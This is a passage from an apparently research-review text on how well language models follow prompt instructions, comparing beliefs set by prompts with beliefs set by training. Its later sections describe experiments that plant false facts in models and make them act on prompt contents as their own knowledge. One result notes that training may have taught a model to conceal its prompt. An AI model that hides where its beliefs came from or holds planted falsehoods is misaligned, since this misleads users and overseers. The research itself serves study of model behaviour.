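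A reminder's content may matter as much as its frequency. In the trading experiments by Baines and colleagues, telling a model to follow the charter, mentioned only by name, did not significantly improve adherence, but supplying the full rules did. A short line such as "remember your guidelines" may therefore do little if the model recalls those guidelines poorly, although it would take up much less space than the full rules.

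### When the conversation contradicts the rule

An instruction can also compete with what the model has already done in the conversation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied small models that use software tools by writing short commands (calls). After a call fails, the program running the model usually adds both the call and the error message to the conversation. Among four possible next calls, the failed one's probability rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Seeing the call's exact text in the conversation made the model more likely to write it again, and the error message did little to offset this.

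Gumaan then added an instruction to the system prompt not to repeat a failed call. The table shows how this and other changes affected the probability of repeating it, compared with the usual record of one failure:

| Change to the conversation | Probability of writing the failed call again |
|---|---|
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | × 1.07 (0.93 to 1.23) |
| Error message that also quotes the call | × 2.0 |
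| The same call fails a second time | × 28 |

The instruction thus made almost no difference, while another copy of the unwanted text made a large one.

The instruction did have some effect when a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights worked freely on 24 tasks. The model solved 58% of them with the instruction and 42% without it. Exact repeats of earlier failures made up 24% of its failed actions with the instruction and 31% without it, but that difference was within the margin of error. Gumaan does not know why the model solved more tasks. Blocking the model from writing a failed call again reduced exact repeats to 8% without changing how many tasks it solved.

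The experiment tested a procedural rule, not retrying a failed call, on models with at most 1.7 billion weights. The tendency to copy weakened with size even in that range, so much larger models may respond better to the instruction. But the experiment suggests a problem with adding more and more prohibitions to a prompt. If the conversation already contains several replies that break a rule, removing or summarising them may work better than repeating the rule. The evidence on negation in training text also favoured showing a model what to do over describing what to avoid.

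### The cost of more rules

More text in a prompt has a cost when it adds demands. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules were always present, such as a range for the word count and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words, and a program checked every rule. The table shows how often a response followed all of them:

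| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

This measure is strict, because breaking one rule out of 80 counts as failure. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in 60% of responses when given ten rules, and in fewer than 2% when given 80.

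But compounding doesn't explain the whole decline. Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would follow all 40 rules in 77% of responses, but it did so in only 24%. The rules seem to have interfered with one another, perhaps because it is hard to fit dozens of required words into a short essay.

Putting the rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, the share of individual rules followed rose 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Moving rules closer to the request therefore does not reliably improve adherence, at least when there are many rules.

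*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) used a more lenient measure, the share of individual instructions a model follows. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, this share fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten. The researchers excluded outright contradictions, but some instructions were still hard to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word.

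To measure this tension, they gave the model each pair of instructions separately and counted how often it failed to follow both. The average total rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. Nearly all of this increase came from adding up more pairs, since each instruction in a list of ten had nine others to conflict with instead of one. A typical pair was no harder in the longer lists. The score also counts instructions that are difficult on their own, so tension is probably only part of the explanation.

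Neither study tested repeated statements of the same rule. Stating 20 rules four times each gives the model 80 statements but only 20 requirements, so they may not be as hard to follow as 80 different rules. Rewording a rule is riskier than repeating it verbatim, because the paraphrase may be stricter than the original and leave the model with two rules to reconcile.

Checking the answer afterwards is an alternative to adding text to the prompt. Elder and colleagues had the model write five revisions of each answer and used a language model to choose the one that followed the most instructions. With ten instructions, this raised the share followed from 66% to 70%. A perfect judge would have raised it to 75%.

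### The same instruction in other words

Rewording an instruction can change whether a model follows it, although wording alone has a modest effect in strong models. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced nine variations of each of 541 prompts with format requirements. Three variations reworded the prompt but kept its requirements, while the other six added a requirement or changed the original requirement or task. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them.

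The rewordings caused much less of this drop. GPT-5 succeeded on the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 88.9%, compared with 92.1% on the originals alone. The score for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model tested, fell from 58.0% to 41.4%, which is still far above the 11% expected if its failures on the four versions had been unrelated. The models mostly failed on the same prompts regardless of phrasing, which suggests that the requirement itself was usually the difficulty.

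Familiar wording did not seem to make an instruction more effective. In two Qwen models, how predictable a prompt was to the model was almost useless for judging whether the model would follow it. This is slight evidence against the idea that memorizing a rule's exact wording makes the rule work better in a prompt, though the researchers did not test rules the models had been deliberately trained to memorize.

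Training on variations did help when Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on new variations of the prompts, paired with answers that met the requirements. The share of cases in which the model handled all ten versions correctly rose steadily, passing 45% after 200 steps, while training on general instructions slightly reduced it. Because the new prompts closely resembled the test and varied the requirements as well as the wording, the gain doesn't show how much rewording alone contributed. It does suggest that developers who want a model to obey a rule in any wording may do better to vary the wording in training than to put every version in the prompt.

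### Beliefs from a prompt and beliefs from training

A prompt can make a model use new information roughly as widely as training does, but the effect is easier to undo. Slocum and colleagues compared their document-trained models with the same model given a false fact in its system prompt. For a fair comparison, they had Claude write 20 of the most convincing prompts it could and used the one that worked best. Both approaches led the model to apply the fact in tasks that never mentioned it.

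The researchers then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact was true. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions. When the fact had been given in a prompt, belief in it fell substantially. The trained models mostly kept their beliefs, except for some facts that contradicted basic knowledge, and sometimes argued back by citing details from their training documents.

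If norms behave in the same way, a user could more easily argue an assistant out of an honesty rule that appears only in the prompt. But the comparison is imperfect, because it is sensible to abandon a false claim after hearing good evidence, while a user's argument against a rule doesn't make the rule false. Developers also train models to give system prompts priority over users, which may protect prompted rules but not prompted facts.

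A developer might try to get the durability of training without training on each new statement. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, attempted this for facts:

1. They had language models write about 10,000 false facts and a varied set of documents for each one.
2. They placed each fact in a marked section of the system prompt, followed by a document that treated it as true.
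3. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to predict the documents, with the prompt visible but left out of the loss.
4. They put new facts in the same section and tested whether the model acted on them as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt.

On simple questions, the model accepted what the prompt contained 9% of the time before training, 65% after training with 100 different facts and 86% after training with 10,000. Each fact had 100 documents, so more facts also meant more text. In a separate test with 40 training facts, the rate was 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Covering more facts may therefore be more useful for teaching this general habit than adding documents about the same facts.

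The method closed only part of the gap with training on a single fact. The model nearly matched that training when it had to reason about a fact's consequences, but it abandoned the fact more often when a question assumed the opposite or a user insisted that the fact was wrong. Reinforcement learning made the model's belief more stable when users pushed back, but slightly less stable on questions that assumed the opposite. It also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, so some of the apparent improvement in other tests could come from the model concealing the prompt better.

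Sutradhar and Roger also put statements about the model's own situation in the marked section and tested this in a few scenarios where a model might misbehave. In these early experiments, it did not clearly change behaviour more than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.
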